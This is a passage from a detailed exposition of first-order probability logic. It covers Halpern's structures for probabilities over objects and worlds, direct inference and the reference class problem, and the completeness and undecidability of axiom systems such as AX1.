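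The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a vase with five black marbles and four white ones, each with weight 1/9. The formula Black(x) is true when x stands for any of the five black marbles, so w_x(Black(x)) = 5/9. But if m names one of the black marbles, w_x(Black(m)) = 1, because Black(m) is true whatever x stands for.

w_x measures a proportion when the weights are equal, and otherwise describes a way of sampling. For example, if larger marbles are easier to grab, the probability of drawing a black marble can differ from the proportion of marbles that are black.

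A weight term can contain variables that it does not bind, and ordinary quantifiers can then bind them. Bacchus (2013), in *Lp*, a logic with a measure on the domain, uses this to state that fewer zoos have a rare animal than a common one:

∀y∀z(Animal(y) ∧ Animal(z) ∧ Rare(y) ∧ ¬Rare(z) → w_x(Zoo(x) ∧ Has(x, z)) > w_x(Zoo(x) ∧ Has(x, y))).

The variables y and z range over all animals, while x is a random object that may be a zoo.

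With only one variable and one-place predicates, a type 1 structure is mathematically the same as a propositional model. Black(x) and Large(x) are true or false of a marble, just as p and q are true or false at a world, and the weights work the same way. Bacchus therefore recovers Nilsson's bounds for proportions of objects. If 60% of objects are P, and "if P then Q" is true of 80%, then between 40% and 80% are Q. So we can't tell from the arithmetic whether a probability is measured over worlds or over objects. The difference appears once the language has names, quantifiers or relations between objects.

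### Type 2 structures put weights on worlds

A type 2 structure has a domain D, a set W of worlds, an interpretation for each world, and a measure on W instead of on D. The weight term w(φ) has no subscript and binds no variables. It denotes the measure of the set of worlds where φ is true under the current assignment, so in w(Black(x)), x stands for the same marble in every world.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's second example, a vase contains four black marbles, four white ones, and a ninth marble that is black at one world and white at the other. Each world has weight 1/2.

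| Object assigned to x | First world | Second world | w(Black(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four black marbles | black | black | 1 |
| Any of the four white marbles | white | white | 0 |
| The last marble | black | white | 1/2 |

The formula ∃x(w(Black(x)) = 1/2) is true because the last marble has probability 1/2 of being black. No marble has probability 5/9 of being black, although five of the nine marbles are black at the first world. The probability 1/2 measures uncertainty about the colour of one marble, whereas 5/9 is the proportion of black marbles in the vase at that world.

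A name can denote different objects at different worlds, so a measure on worlds can represent a random draw. We can model a draw from the first vase, whose colours are all known, with nine equally probable worlds. Each marble has the same colour at every world, but the name "drawn" denotes a different marble at each. Then w(Black(drawn)) = 5/9. However, ∃x(w(Black(x)) = 5/9) is false, because each marble has probability 1 or 0 of being black. The usual inference from a statement about a named thing to "there is something of which this is true" can therefore fail.

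This method works less well when we are also uncertain about the vase's contents. If the last marble is equally likely to be black or white, we need eighteen worlds, one for each combination of its colour and a draw. The probability that the drawn marble is black is then (1/2 × 5/9) + (1/2 × 4/9) = 1/2. A vase known to be half black would give the same probability, so w(Black(drawn)) does not distinguish uncertainty about the vase from the mixture of colours inside it. The statement "with probability 1/2, five ninths of the marbles are black" captures the difference, but expressing it directly, without a formula that counts marbles, requires measures on both worlds and objects, as in Halpern's type 3 structures.

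### Drawing more than one object

Suppose we draw a marble from the first vase, put it back and draw again. To express the probability of a black marble followed by a white one, we need a term that binds two variables. Halpern and Bacchus both use the product measure, which gives a pair of objects the product of their weights. Each pair of marbles then has weight 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, and 5 × 4 = 20 pairs consist of a black marble followed by a white one, so

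w_(x,y)(Black(x) ∧ ¬Black(y)) = 20/81.

This is 5/9 × 4/9, the probability for two independent draws with replacement. The same marble comes up twice with probability 9/81 = 1/9.

For draws without replacement, we can condition on x ≠ y. The 72 pairs of different marbles have a total weight of 72/81, so the answer is 20/72 = 5/18, the same as 5/9 × 4/8 for draws in sequence. With unequal weights, conditioning no longer gives the probability for draws in sequence. Suppose a, b and c have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In sequence, we draw a and then b with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but conditioning the product measure on x ≠ y gives (1/8)/(5/8) = 1/5.

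Bacchus points out that the product measure makes the draws independent, but the properties of a single object can still depend on each other. For instance, all the large marbles may be black. He explains that the product measure also keeps the terms coherent, so that reordering the subscripts or adding a tautology about an extra variable doesn't change the value.

The order matters when one weight term is inside another. Kuyper and Terwijn (2013) note in *Model Theory of Measure Spaces and Probability Logic* that three objects are enough to show this. For example, suppose Ann trusts herself and Bea, Bea trusts herself and Cal, and Cal trusts nobody. Each has weight 1/3.

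- At least two thirds of the people trust at least two thirds of the people, because Ann and Bea do.
- But it is false that at least two thirds of the people have the trust of at least two thirds. Two people trust Bea, but only one trusts Ann and only one trusts Cal.

Both claims use the same relation, and w_(x,y)(Trusts(x, y)) is 4/9 in either order. The difference comes from applying a threshold to one variable before measuring the other. This difference also shows that nesting is not redundant in type 1 structures, since the value of w_y(Trusts(x, y)) depends on x.

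### "Most birds fly" needs a conditional probability

The formula w_x(Bird(x) → Fly(x)) > 0.9 does not express "more than 90% of birds fly", because Bird(x) → Fly(x) is true of everything that isn't a bird. Suppose a domain has 1,000 animals with equal weights, of which 50 are birds and only 10 of the birds fly. The conditional is true of the 950 other animals and the 10 flying birds, so its probability is 0.96, although only 20% of the birds fly.

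The correct translation considers only the birds:

w_x(Fly(x) | Bird(x)) > 0.9, where w_x(Fly(x) | Bird(x)) = w_x(Fly(x) ∧ Bird(x)) / w_x(Bird(x)).

In the example, this conditional probability is 10/50 = 0.2, so the claim is false, as it should be. Penguins and ostriches lower the proportion without refuting the formula.

Bacchus's logic also has functions from objects to numbers, such as weight or height, and variables that range over numbers. It can state that the heights of adult men follow a normal distribution with a mean of 177 cm and a standard deviation of 13 cm. It can also state that the proportion of flying birds falls with weight: for every number a, the proportion is higher among birds lighter than a than among birds heavier than a. (Strictly, we should consider only values of a with birds on both sides, because otherwise one of the ratios has a denominator of 0.)

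### Probability quantifiers

Model theorists had studied measures on a domain before Halpern and Bacchus. In 1976, H. Jerome Keisler introduced a logic with the quantifier (Px ≥ r), which means "for a set of x with measure at least r". He and Douglas Hoover developed the subject. In a type 1 structure, (Px ≥ r)φ is true exactly when w_x(φ) ≥ r. This quantifier compares one measure with one number, as L_r does for worlds, whereas weight terms can also occur in sums and products.

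Keisler and Lotfallah's *Almost Everywhere Elimination of Probability Quantifiers* applies probability quantifiers to finite models in which all objects have equal weight. For r strictly between 0 and 1, "for at least r of all y" is weaker than "for all y" and stronger than "for some y". *A duality theoretic view on limits of finite structures* (2020) uses similar quantifiers for graphs, for example to state that at least half of the vertices have loops.

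Keisler and Lotfallah also put a measure on the models, which shows the two kinds of probability side by side. If a separate fair coin toss decides whether the predicate R is true of each of n objects, every outcome is a different world. As n grows, the probability of "at least three quarters of the objects are R" approaches 0, that of "at least a quarter are R" approaches 1, and that of "at least half are R" approaches 1/2. The quoted fractions are proportions of objects, while 0, 1 and 1/2 are limits of probabilities over worlds. With a two-place relation, there may be no limit. The probability that some object bears the relation to exactly half of the objects is 0 whenever n is odd, but approaches 1 through even values of n.

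Keisler's main logic drops ∀ and ∃. *Approximate equivalence relations* (2024) also mostly uses a logic with only probability quantifiers, and describes this as a severe restriction on the logic's interpretative power. Kuyper and Terwijn study a compromise from learning theory. Observing one object with a property proves that such an object exists, but no finite sample from a large domain proves that every object has the property. They therefore keep the ordinary meaning of "there is", but take "for all" to mean "for a set of measure at least 1 − ε". If ε is 0.1 and a vase holds 95 black marbles and 5 white ones, "all marbles are black" and "some marble is white" are both true.

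### What Halpern's simplifications leave out

Speranski and Grefenshtein define the standard versions of type 1 and type 2 structures under the simplifying assumptions that the measures are discrete and that all worlds have the same domain and share one measure.

A measure is discrete if only countably many points have positive weight and these weights add up to 1. Every set of points then has a probability, which is the sum of the weights in it, so every formula has one too. But a discrete measure cannot represent a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1, or an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses. It also cannot represent a uniform draw from all the natural numbers, because infinitely many equal weights add up to either 0 or infinity.

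This assumption affects which formulas are valid. If the language has an equality sign, ∃x(w_y(y = x) > 0), "some object has positive weight", is true in every discrete type 1 structure but false for the uniform measure on the numbers between 0 and 1. In type 2 structures, discreteness makes this principle valid:

∀x(w(φ) = 1) → w(∀x φ) = 1.

If the measure over worlds is discrete and φ has probability 1 for each object, then φ is true of each object at every world with positive weight, so ∀x φ is true at all those worlds. In Frisch and Haddawy's counterexample, a real number is picked at random, and each value has probability 1 of not being picked although some value is certain to be picked. The inference fails there only because the measure is not discrete.

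Without discreteness, we must ensure that formulas define measurable sets, and the quantifiers are the main obstacle. If we draw a two-place relation as a region of a square, the set of x that bear it to some y is the region's projection onto one side. The projection of a measurable region need not be measurable, which is why Keisler left out ∀ and ∃. *A Logic for Default Reasoning About Probabilities* (2013) points out that this problem disappears for finite and countable domains, because every set of tuples can be measurable. For larger domains, Kuyper and Terwijn keep ∃ but accept only models in which the basic relations are measurable under the product measure and every set that a formula defines in one variable is measurable.

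The second requirement excludes models like the following. Suppose an uncountable domain is ordered so that each object has only countably many objects before it. Suppose also that every countable set has measure 0 and every set that leaves out only countably many objects has measure 1. For each x, the probability that a random y comes after x is 1, but for each y, the probability that a random x comes before y is 0. So the probability that a random x comes before a random y seems to be 1 or 0, depending on which we consider first, and the relation has no probability under the product measure. Kuyper and Terwijn prove that excluding such models changes which sentences are valid in their logic. For instance, when ε is above 0, the requirement guarantees that any linear ordering has an object such that the objects at or below it have measure at least 1 − ε, whereas in the example the objects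 at or below any given one have measure 0.

If every world has the same domain, which Tomović and colleagues also assume, we can't be uncertain about which objects exist. If we allowed the domain to vary, x could stand for a marble that doesn't exist at some worlds, and we would have to decide whether Black(x) is true there. A common solution is to include every possible marble in one large domain and add a predicate for being in the vase. Uncertainty about the number of marbles then becomes uncertainty about how many objects satisfy the predicate, but a formula about all marbles in the vase has to mention the predicate explicitly.

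The assumption of one measure for all worlds makes some nested weight terms redundant in type 2 structures, but not all of them, as it does in propositional logics. For any one marble x, w(Black(x)) = 1/2 is true at every world or at none, so its own probability is 1 or 0. But the inner term still depends on x, and this matters when a quantifier inside the outer term binds x. In the example with the last marble,

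w(∃x(Black(x) ∧ w(Black(x)) = 1/2)) = 1/2,

because only the last marble meets the inner condition, and it is black at one of the two worlds. Without the inner condition, the value would be 1, since some marble is black at both worlds. World-dependent measures go further and allow even a statement about the probability of one particular marble being black to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

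## When should a frequency fix a degree of belief?

Halpern's type 3 structures have a domain D of objects with a measure μ_D, a set W of worlds with a measure μ_W, and an interpretation of the names and predicates at each world. The terms w_x(φ) and w(φ) keep their meanings from type 1 and type 2 structures respectively, but the value of w_x(φ) can now differ from world to world.

Formulas can now compare the two kinds of probability or nest one in the other:

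- "Tweety is more likely to fly than a random bird" becomes w(Fly(tweety)) > w_x(Fly(x) | Bird(x)).
- "With probability at least 0.8, more than 90% of birds fly" becomes w(w_x(Fly(x) | Bird(x)) > 0.9) ≥ 0.8.

### When a belief about a statistic is trivial

A symbol is rigid if its interpretation is the same at every world. If Bird and Fly are rigid and all worlds share the measure μ_D, then the proportion of birds that fly is the same at every world. The statement "more than 90% of birds fly" is therefore true at every world or at none, so its probability is 1 or 0, and the model cannot represent uncertainty about the proportion.

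We can allow for uncertainty in two ways. One is to let the predicates vary. Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (2013), in *Generating New Beliefs From Old*, give every object the same weight at every world, but different birds can fly at different worlds, so the proportion of birds that fly can vary. The other is to let the domain measure vary, replacing μ_D with a separate measure for each world. This suits uncertainty about a sampling method, as when we know the colour of every marble in a machine but not which marbles it tends to release.

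### Direct inference and Miller's principle

Direct inference is the step from a statistic to a degree of belief about an individual. Its simplest form is the schema

w(φ(a)) = w_x(φ(x)),

where a is a name that does not occur in φ(x). If 5/9 of the marbles are black, for example, the drawn marble is black with probability 5/9. Miller's principle, named after the philosopher David Miller, makes the degree of belief conditional on the statistic:

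for every number r, w(φ(a) | w_x(φ(x)) = r) = r.

Halpern proved that the two are equivalent in type 3 structures with a single domain measure if every symbol in φ except a is rigid.

1. Since the domain measure and the symbols in φ(x) do not vary, w_x(φ(x)) has the same value q at every world.
2. For r = q, the condition in Miller's principle is true at every world, so conditioning on it changes nothing. The principle therefore requires w(φ(a)) = q, which is the direct-inference schema.
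3. For any other r, the condition is true at no world. To avoid dividing by 0, we write the principle as w(φ(a) ∧ w_x(φ(x)) = r) = r · w(w_x(φ(x)) = r). Both sides are 0, so the principle adds no further requirement.

The equivalence therefore holds only when we are certain of the statistic. To see how it fails otherwise, suppose a machine holds one black marble and one white one. It releases one of them with probability 3/4, but we don't know which. The name "drawn" denotes the marble that comes out. The last three columns are alternative measures on the worlds.

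| World | Domain weight of the black marble | Marble drawn | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | black | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | white | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | black | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | white | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Measure A satisfies Miller's principle. The probability of a black draw is (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4 given that the black marble has domain weight 3/4, and 1/4 given that it has weight 1/4. But the unconditional probability of a black draw is 1/2, which is not the statistic at any world, so the direct-inference schema is false at every world. With measure B, a black draw has probability 3/4 whatever the machine favours, so the schema is true at worlds 1 and 2, but Miller's principle is false.

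A single domain measure does not preserve the equivalence if the predicates vary from world to world. In the earlier vase example, all marbles had equal weight and the ninth was equally likely to be black or white. A random draw from that vase satisfies Miller's principle, but the drawn marble is black with probability 1/2, while the statistic for black is 5/9 or 4/9, depending on the color of the ninth marble.

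When we don't know the statistic, Miller's principle is the better guide. It makes the degree of belief the average of the statistic's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Frisch and Haddawy list this averaging condition as a separate constraint. It is weaker than Miller's principle, because measure C satisfies it but violates the principle, since the draw there has nothing to do with the machine's preference. The averaging condition still implies a constraint that Skyrms proposed. In this setting, Skyrms's constraint means that if someone is certain that a statistic lies in some interval, their degree of belief must lie in that interval too.

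In Miller's principle, r must stand for a number. Suppose we replace it with the term w_x(¬φ(x)), whose value can vary from world to world. The condition is then that φ and ¬φ are equally common, so each has domain measure 1/2. If this condition has positive probability, the correct principle gives φ(a) a conditional probability of 1/2. The faulty substitution equates that probability with w_x(¬φ(x)), which must therefore be 1/2 at every world. If there were a positive probability that half of all birds fly, it would follow that half of them do. Miller published a paradox of this kind in 1966.

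Other versions of the principle replace the statistic with an objective chance or an expert's opinion. None of them holds for every probability measure. Halpern gives the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions are wrong far more often than right. Someone who knows this has good reason not to adopt the forecaster's probabilities.

### Why the schema needs restrictions

If we let φ(x) be "x = a", the left side of the direct-inference schema is w(a = a), which is 1. The right side is w_x(x = a), the domain weight of the object that a denotes. If the domain is nine equally weighted marbles, the schema would give 1 = 1/9.

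The rule that a must not occur in φ(x) excludes this case, but the same problem arises when the individual has a second name. If we are certain that Tweety is also called Tim, then w(tweety = tim) is 1, while w_x(x = tim) may be tiny. The problem also arises with ordinary predicates, since someone who knows that Tweety is a penguin gives "Tweety is a penguin" probability 1, however few penguins there are.

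Suppose each object d has a rigid name n. Applied to "x = n", the schema requires the probability that a is d to equal the domain weight of d. If this holds for every object, the schema follows for all formulas built from rigid symbols. So the schema fits a name like "drawn", whose object is treated as if it had been picked at random, but not the name of a bird we already know something about.

The natural repair is to condition both sides on what we know about a:

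w(φ(a) | ψ(a)) = w_x(φ(x) | ψ(x)).

Bacchus builds on this idea with a belief function that assigns a degree of belief to a statement about Tweety. It replaces the name "Tweety" with a variable, both in the statement and in everything we know about Tweety, and takes the statistical probability of the statement given that knowledge. If we know only that Tweety is a bird and that more than 90% of birds fly, our degree of belief that Tweety flies is above 0.9. "Tweety is Tweety" correctly gets a degree of belief of 1, because it becomes "x = x", which is true of everything.

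If we know that Tweety is Tim, replacing only Tweety's name with a variable leaves the condition "x = tim". Only one object satisfies this, so the proportion that flies is 1 or 0. We can avoid this by replacing each name with its own variable. If all birds have equal weight, the pairs of birds that satisfy "x = y" correspond to single birds, so the result is the proportion of all birds that fly.

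For Bacchus, the main difficulty arises when we know more about the individual, for example that Tweety is a penguin. The relevant statistic is then the proportion of penguins that fly, which the knowledge base may not contain. If we know only that 92 of 100 birds fly and that 5 of the 100 are penguins, anywhere from none to all five of the penguins may fly. We therefore have to decide whether a larger class, such as all birds, is still a suitable basis for the degree of belief.

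We may also be unsure which class an individual belongs to. In an example from *Generating New Beliefs From Old*, a birdwatcher knows that 70% of red birds and 10% of other birds are cardinals, and is 80% sure that a bird she glimpsed was red. Weighting the two statistics by her confidence gives a degree of belief of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58 that the bird was a cardinal. This calculation applies Jeffrey's rule, a method for updating on uncertain evidence.

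### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the class whose statistics we use for an individual. Reichenbach (1949) advised choosing the narrowest class for which we have suitable statistics. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues illustrate this in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996) with Eric, a patient with jaundice. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and we have no statistics for a narrower class that includes Eric, we should believe to degree 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis.

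The advice works only if we limit what counts as a class. Consider the class of jaundiced patients without hepatitis, with Eric added:

(Jaun(x) ∧ ¬Hep(x)) ∨ x = eric.

Suppose there are 1,000 jaundiced patients and 800 have hepatitis. The artificial class contains the 200 who don't, plus Eric if he isn't already among them. At most one of its members has hepatitis, so the proportion is at most 1/201. Eric belongs to this class, it is narrower than the class of all jaundiced patients, and we know its statistics well. Under Reichenbach's rule, we should therefore be almost certain that Eric doesn't have hepatitis. We can construct a class like this for almost any individual and property.

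Henry Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock responded by excluding classes defined with "or", including this one. But some such classes are useful. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, using a combined figure of 2% for the babies of two populations. Under this restriction, a doctor who has only the combined figure could not use it for a baby from either population. Kyburg noted that the restrictions also fail to exclude some artificial classes.

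Narrow classes often have poor statistics as well. Suppose between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, and all we know about magpies is that between 0% and 99% of them do. For a magpie, Reichenbach's rule gives the nearly useless range from 0 to 0.99. Yet if the upper limit were 100%, the range would contain no information, and we would use the figures for all birds instead. It is hard to see why one percentage point should matter so much. Kyburg's strength rule avoids this problem by using the wider class when its statistics are more precise and do not conflict with those of the narrower class. Our degree of belief that the magpie chirps is then between 0.7 and 0.8.

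In *The Reference Class*, Kyburg (1983) admitted that his earlier system had made it hard to be sure of having the right reference class. He based a new framework on a definition of randomness in which an individual can be a random member of a class relative to what we know, even if no one selected it by lot.

Choosing the narrower class or the more precise figure doesn't help when classes merely overlap. Suppose Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. We know that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, but we have no figure for people with both. Kyburg's system gives the range from 0 to 1 for the probability that Fred gets heart disease. Bacchus and colleagues object that Fred's doctor still has to act, and that the degree of belief should combine the two figures. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*,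 likewise argues against Reichenbach that we can often draw a conclusion from two overlapping classes.

How to combine the figures depends on a third one, the rate in the population as a whole. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, argues for a function that takes all three. If the rates in the two classes are r and s and the general rate is a, the expected rate among people in both classes is

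rs(1 − a) / (rs(1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − s)a).

We get the same formula by assuming that high cholesterol and heavy smoking are independent among people who get heart disease, and also among those who don't. If the general rate is 5%, the estimate for Fred is about 25%, higher than the 15% for high cholesterol or the 9% for heavy smoking, because each condition raises the risk. If the general rate is 12%, smoking is a sign of lower risk, and the estimate is about 11%. A simple average of 15% and 9% would be the same in both cases.

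### Pollock's defence of direct inference

Pollock also tries to explain why direct inference is reasonable. He distinguishes generic probabilities, which relate properties, from singular probabilities, which concern particular cases. "The probability that an adult man of Slavic descent is lactose intolerant" is generic. A doctor treating Herman, who is such a man, needs the singular probability that Herman is lactose intolerant.

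Generic probabilities are not always actual frequencies. If someone tosses a fair coin once and then destroys it, the frequency of heads is 1 or 0, although the probability was 1/2. Pollock therefore uses the proportion among all physically possible cases, each a pair of a world and an object. A type 3 structure has separate measures for worlds and objects, whereas Pollock's theory assigns proportions to sets of these pairs.

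Let K be everything the agent has good reason to believe. For Pollock, the singular probability that a has the property F is the generic probability of F among pairs of a world and an object in which K is true at the world and the object is a. The condition "x = a", which caused the trouble with the simple schema, is now part of the reference class. Nobody can collect statistics for this class, so we need a reason to estimate the proportion of Fs in it from a wider class.

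Pollock's reason comes from counting subsets. Suppose 900 of 1,000 birds fly. Most subsets of the 1,000 have about 500 members, of which about 450 fly. In more than 95% of the subsets, between 88% and 92% of the birds fly, and the proportions cluster more tightly as the total grows. If we know nothing special about a subset, we can therefore expect its proportion to be close to that of the whole. For example, if 7% of 20-year-old male drivers in Maryland have an accident in a given year, we don't change the figure for a driver whose girlfriend is called Martha.

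This is a default that we give up when we learn more. A different figure for a narrower class takes precedence, so Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes follows without being a basic rule. Pollock adds that the properties must be projectible, meaning roughly that they are suitable for generalising from samples, and concedes that no one has a good analysis of this notion.

The counting argument treats all subsets alike, but the classes we use in practice are not typical subsets. Penguins differ from other birds in ways that affect flight, and biologists distinguish them partly because of such differences. The argument therefore justifies only a starting point, like a prior probability, for someone with no relevant information.

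### The Bayesian reply

The definition of a type 3 structure does not connect the two measures. In a model where 90% of birds fly at every world and we know only that Tweety is a bird, "Tweety flies" can have probability 0.01. This would be an odd opinion, but it violates no axiom of probability. Bacchus and colleagues note that the only necessary relationship between statistics and degrees of belief is that both obey these axioms.

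A Bayesian can accept this and treat direct inference as a constraint on prior probabilities, the degrees of belief that someone has before taking the evidence into account. For Tweety, the constraint is

w(Fly(tweety) | Bird(tweety) ∧ w_x(Fly(x) | Bird(x)) = r) = r.

A frequency should fix our prior degree of belief, but not necessarily later ones. Once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, our degree of belief that Tweety flies should be low, even if we know that 90% of birds fly. If the prior gives penguins a low probability of flying, conditioning it on all the evidence produces this change without our having to select a reference class.

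The prior must determine the degree of belief instead. In the magpie example, someone might consider every proportion of chirping magpies from 0 to 0.99 equally likely. By Miller's principle for magpies, that person's degree of belief that a given magpie chirps is 0.495. Another person might expect magpies to resemble other birds and concentrate the prior near 0.75, which makes the degree of belief about 0.75. Both priors satisfy Miller's principle. The question of which class to use is thus replaced by the question of how similar magpies are to other birds. This seems better, because knowledge of birds can help to answer the new question, while a general rule about classes can't.

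Bayesians disagree about how much further to restrict the prior. Subjective Bayesians leave much of it to the individual, while objective Bayesians impose more constraints. The random-worlds method of Bacchus and colleagues goes as far as giving every world the same prior probability. Williamson's *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (2022) defends probabilistic accounts of induction against Gerhard Schurz, who prefers Reichenbach's narrowest-class principle. Another option is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties degrees of belief to the chance of the particular event. If we know that chance, we don't need to choose a class, but we often have to estimate chances from frequencies in some class.

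In *The New Tweety Puzzle*, Unterhuber and Schurz (2013) argue that a single subjective probability function can't adequately describe what a person believes at a given time. The difficulty is clear when the function covers only statements about Tweety. Someone who is certain that Tweety is a penguin, and therefore a bird, gives "Tweety flies" a low probability. Conditioning on "Tweety is a bird" changes nothing, since that statement already has probability 1, so the function doesn't reflect the person's belief that birds generally fly. In a type 3 structure, that belief concerns w_x(Fly(x) | Bird(x)), which can stay above 0.9 at every world while w(Fly(tweety)) is close to 0. A Bayesian can therefore keep a single function for degrees of belief, provided that it also covers statistical statements.

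## Is there a complete proof system once quantifiers are added?

Miller's principle quantifies over numbers ("for every number r"), and "some marble is black with probability 1/2" quantifies over objects. The axioms for propositional weight formulas cover neither kind of quantifier. Halpern's first-order logics have two sorts of variables, one for objects in the domain and one for real numbers. Halpern proposed an axiom system called AX1 for type 1 structures, which have a probability measure on the domain.

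### The system AX1

AX1 starts with the axioms and rules of first-order logic and adds the axioms of real closed fields. An ordered field is a number system whose arithmetic and order obey the usual laws. It is real closed if every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. Tarski proved that these axioms yield every truth about the real numbers that we can express with addition, multiplication, order and quantifiers over numbers. The rest of AX1 concerns weight terms:

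| Name | Axiom or rule | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| PD1 | ∀x φ → w_x(φ) = 1 | Whatever is true of all objects has probability 1 |
| PD2 | w_x(φ) ≥ 0 | No probability is negative |
| PD3 | w_x(φ ∧ ψ) + w_x(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = w_x(φ) | The probabilities of two non-overlapping parts add up |
| PD4 | w_x(φ(x)) = w_z(φ(z)), if z is a new variable | The choice of bound variable makes no difference |
| PD5 | w_(x,y)(φ ∧ ψ) = w_x(φ) · w_y(ψ), if y is not free in φ and x is not free in ψ | Separate draws are independent |
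| RPD1 | From φ ↔ ψ, infer w_x(φ) = w_x(ψ) | Provably equivalent formulas have the same probability |

Each line also holds for lists of variables. PD2, PD3 and the rule are familiar from the propositional system. PD1 connects probability with "for all", but only in one direction, because a formula with probability 1 can be false of an object that has weight 0. PD5 describes the product measure. PD5 needs its condition on variables because "x trusts y and y trusts x" does not split into a claim about x and a separate claim about y.

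Suppose we know only that 5/9 of the marbles in a vase are black, and we draw twice with replacement. AX1 proves that black followed by white has probability 20/81:

1. PD5 separates the draws: w_(x,y)(Black(x) ∧ ¬Black(y)) = w_x(Black(x)) · w_y(¬Black(y)).
2. PD4 renames a variable: w_y(¬Black(y)) = w_x(¬Black(x)).
3. PD3, with "true" as φ and Black(x) as ψ, gives w_x(Black(x)) + w_x(¬Black(x)) = w_x(true), once the rule has simplified the two terms on the left.
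4. PD1 gives w_x(true) = 1.
5. By the field axioms, w_x(¬Black(x)) = 4/9, and 5/9 · 4/9 = 20/81.

The same steps work for an unknown proportion r and give r(1 − r). By the field axioms, r(1 − r) is at most 1/4, so the probability of black followed by white is at most 1/4 whatever the vase contains.

### Where AX1 is complete

AX1 proves every valid formula if the language has only unary (one-place) predicates and no equality sign. With k predicates, there are at most 2ᵏ kinds of object; the predicates Black and Large, for example, give four kinds of marble. The truth of a sentence depends only on which kinds occur, the total weight of each kind, and the kind of each named object. "For all x" becomes a finite conjunction with one part for each kind that occurs. The sentence becomes a statement about at most 2ᵏ real numbers, and Tarski's procedure can decide whether it is true.

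AX1 is also complete for domains of at most N objects, if we add an axiom that states the limit:

∃x₁ … ∃x_N ∀y (y = x₁ ∨ … ∨ y = x_N).

Halpern's system for type 2 structures, which have their probability measure on the worlds, is complete under the same restriction. This restriction is serious. According to Tomović and colleagues, Bacchus argued that many domains of interest are infinite and that even a finite domain may have no fixed upper limit on its size.

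If a machine can check a system's proofs, that system cannot prove exactly the sentences that hold in finite domains of every size. This is true even without probability, as long as the language has a binary (two-place) predicate. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no machine can list the first-order sentences of such a language that are true in every finite domain. But a machine can list the theorems of any system whose proofs it can check, by going through all possible proofs in order of length.

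If the language has an equality sign, this result carries over to probability logic with unrestricted domains. Consider the sentence

∃r (r > 0 ∧ ∀x (w_y(y = x) ≥ r)).

It states that, for some positive number r, every object has weight at least r. There can then be at most 1/r objects, so at most ten if r is 1/10. The sentence is therefore false in every infinite domain, and true in every finite domain if the weights are equal. If F is this sentence and σ is any ordinary first-order sentence, then F → σ is valid exactly when σ is true in all finite domains. A complete system for type 1 structures would let a machine list these sentences σ, which is impossible.

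Once quantifiers are added, every sound system with checkable proofs leaves some valid formulas unprovable. In the propositional case, the only things finite proofs could not establish were some consequences of infinitely many premises.

### How far validity lies beyond proof

Martín Abadi and Halpern proved much stronger results, first published in 1989, which Speranski and Grefenshtein restate. These results do not require equality in the language. A single binary predicate is enough to make the validity problem Π²₁-complete for type 1 structures, and a single unary predicate is enough for type 2 structures.

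Π²₁ is a class of statements about the natural numbers. First-order arithmetic has quantifiers over numbers, as in "every number greater than 1 has a prime factor". Second-order arithmetic also has quantifiers over sets of numbers. It can express statements about real numbers too, because a set of numbers can encode a real number's binary digits. A Π²₁ statement begins with "for every collection of sets of numbers" and continues with a statement of second-order arithmetic. Calling validity Π²₁-complete means that one mechanical procedure can turn any Π²₁ statement into a formula that is valid exactly when the statement is true, and another can translate in the opposite direction.

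The continuum hypothesis shows how much this includes. It states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Equivalently, we can order the real numbers so that each has only countably many others before it. The negation, that no such ordering exists, is a Π²₁ statement. So there is a formula about probabilities over worlds, with one unary predicate, that is valid if and only if the continuum hypothesis is false. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, so they don't settle whether this formula is valid.

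A logic has no complete proof system if the truths of first-order arithmetic can be translated into its valid formulas. A machine that could list the valid formulas could decide any arithmetical statement by listing them until the translation of the statement or of its negation appeared. The work of Gödel and Turing implies that no machine can decide every arithmetical statement. Speranski (2017) also rules out a complete system for several quantified probability logics, in which validity is more complex than truth in first-order arithmetic.

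### Building numbers out of events

A formula about probabilities can encode arithmetic because objects can stand for events. In a type 2 structure with one unary predicate U, each object has an event, the set of worlds where U is true of it, so quantifying over objects amounts to quantifying over these events. Weight terms can then express relations between the events. For example, w(U(x) ∧ ¬U(y)) = 0 means that the event of x is contained in the event of y, except for a set of worlds of weight 0.

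Speranski and Grefenshtein construct a formula that forces half of the total probability into an infinite grid of non-overlapping events. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the event in row i and column j has probability 1/(2ⁱ⁺¹ · 3ʲ⁺¹).

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | … | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1/6 | 1/18 | 1/54 | … | 1/4 |
| Row 1 | 1/12 | 1/36 | 1/108 | … | 1/8 |
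| Row 2 | 1/24 | 1/72 | 1/216 | … | 1/16 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Whole column | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 | … | 1/2 |

No two cells have the same probability, so a cell's probability identifies it. The rows represent the natural numbers. Row 0 stands for 0, and the row for n + 1 is half as probable as the row for n.

An event made up of cells represents a relation between numbers. The event for "less than" contains every cell whose column number is greater than its row number. To check whether 1 is less than 2, we look at the cell in row 1 and column 2, which has probability 1/108. This cell is in the event, so 1 is less than 2.

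The formula must also match each row with the column of the same number. It does this using the event made up of the diagonal cells, whose probabilities are 1/6, 1/36, 1/216 and so on. Row n and column m meet on the diagonal only if n = m.

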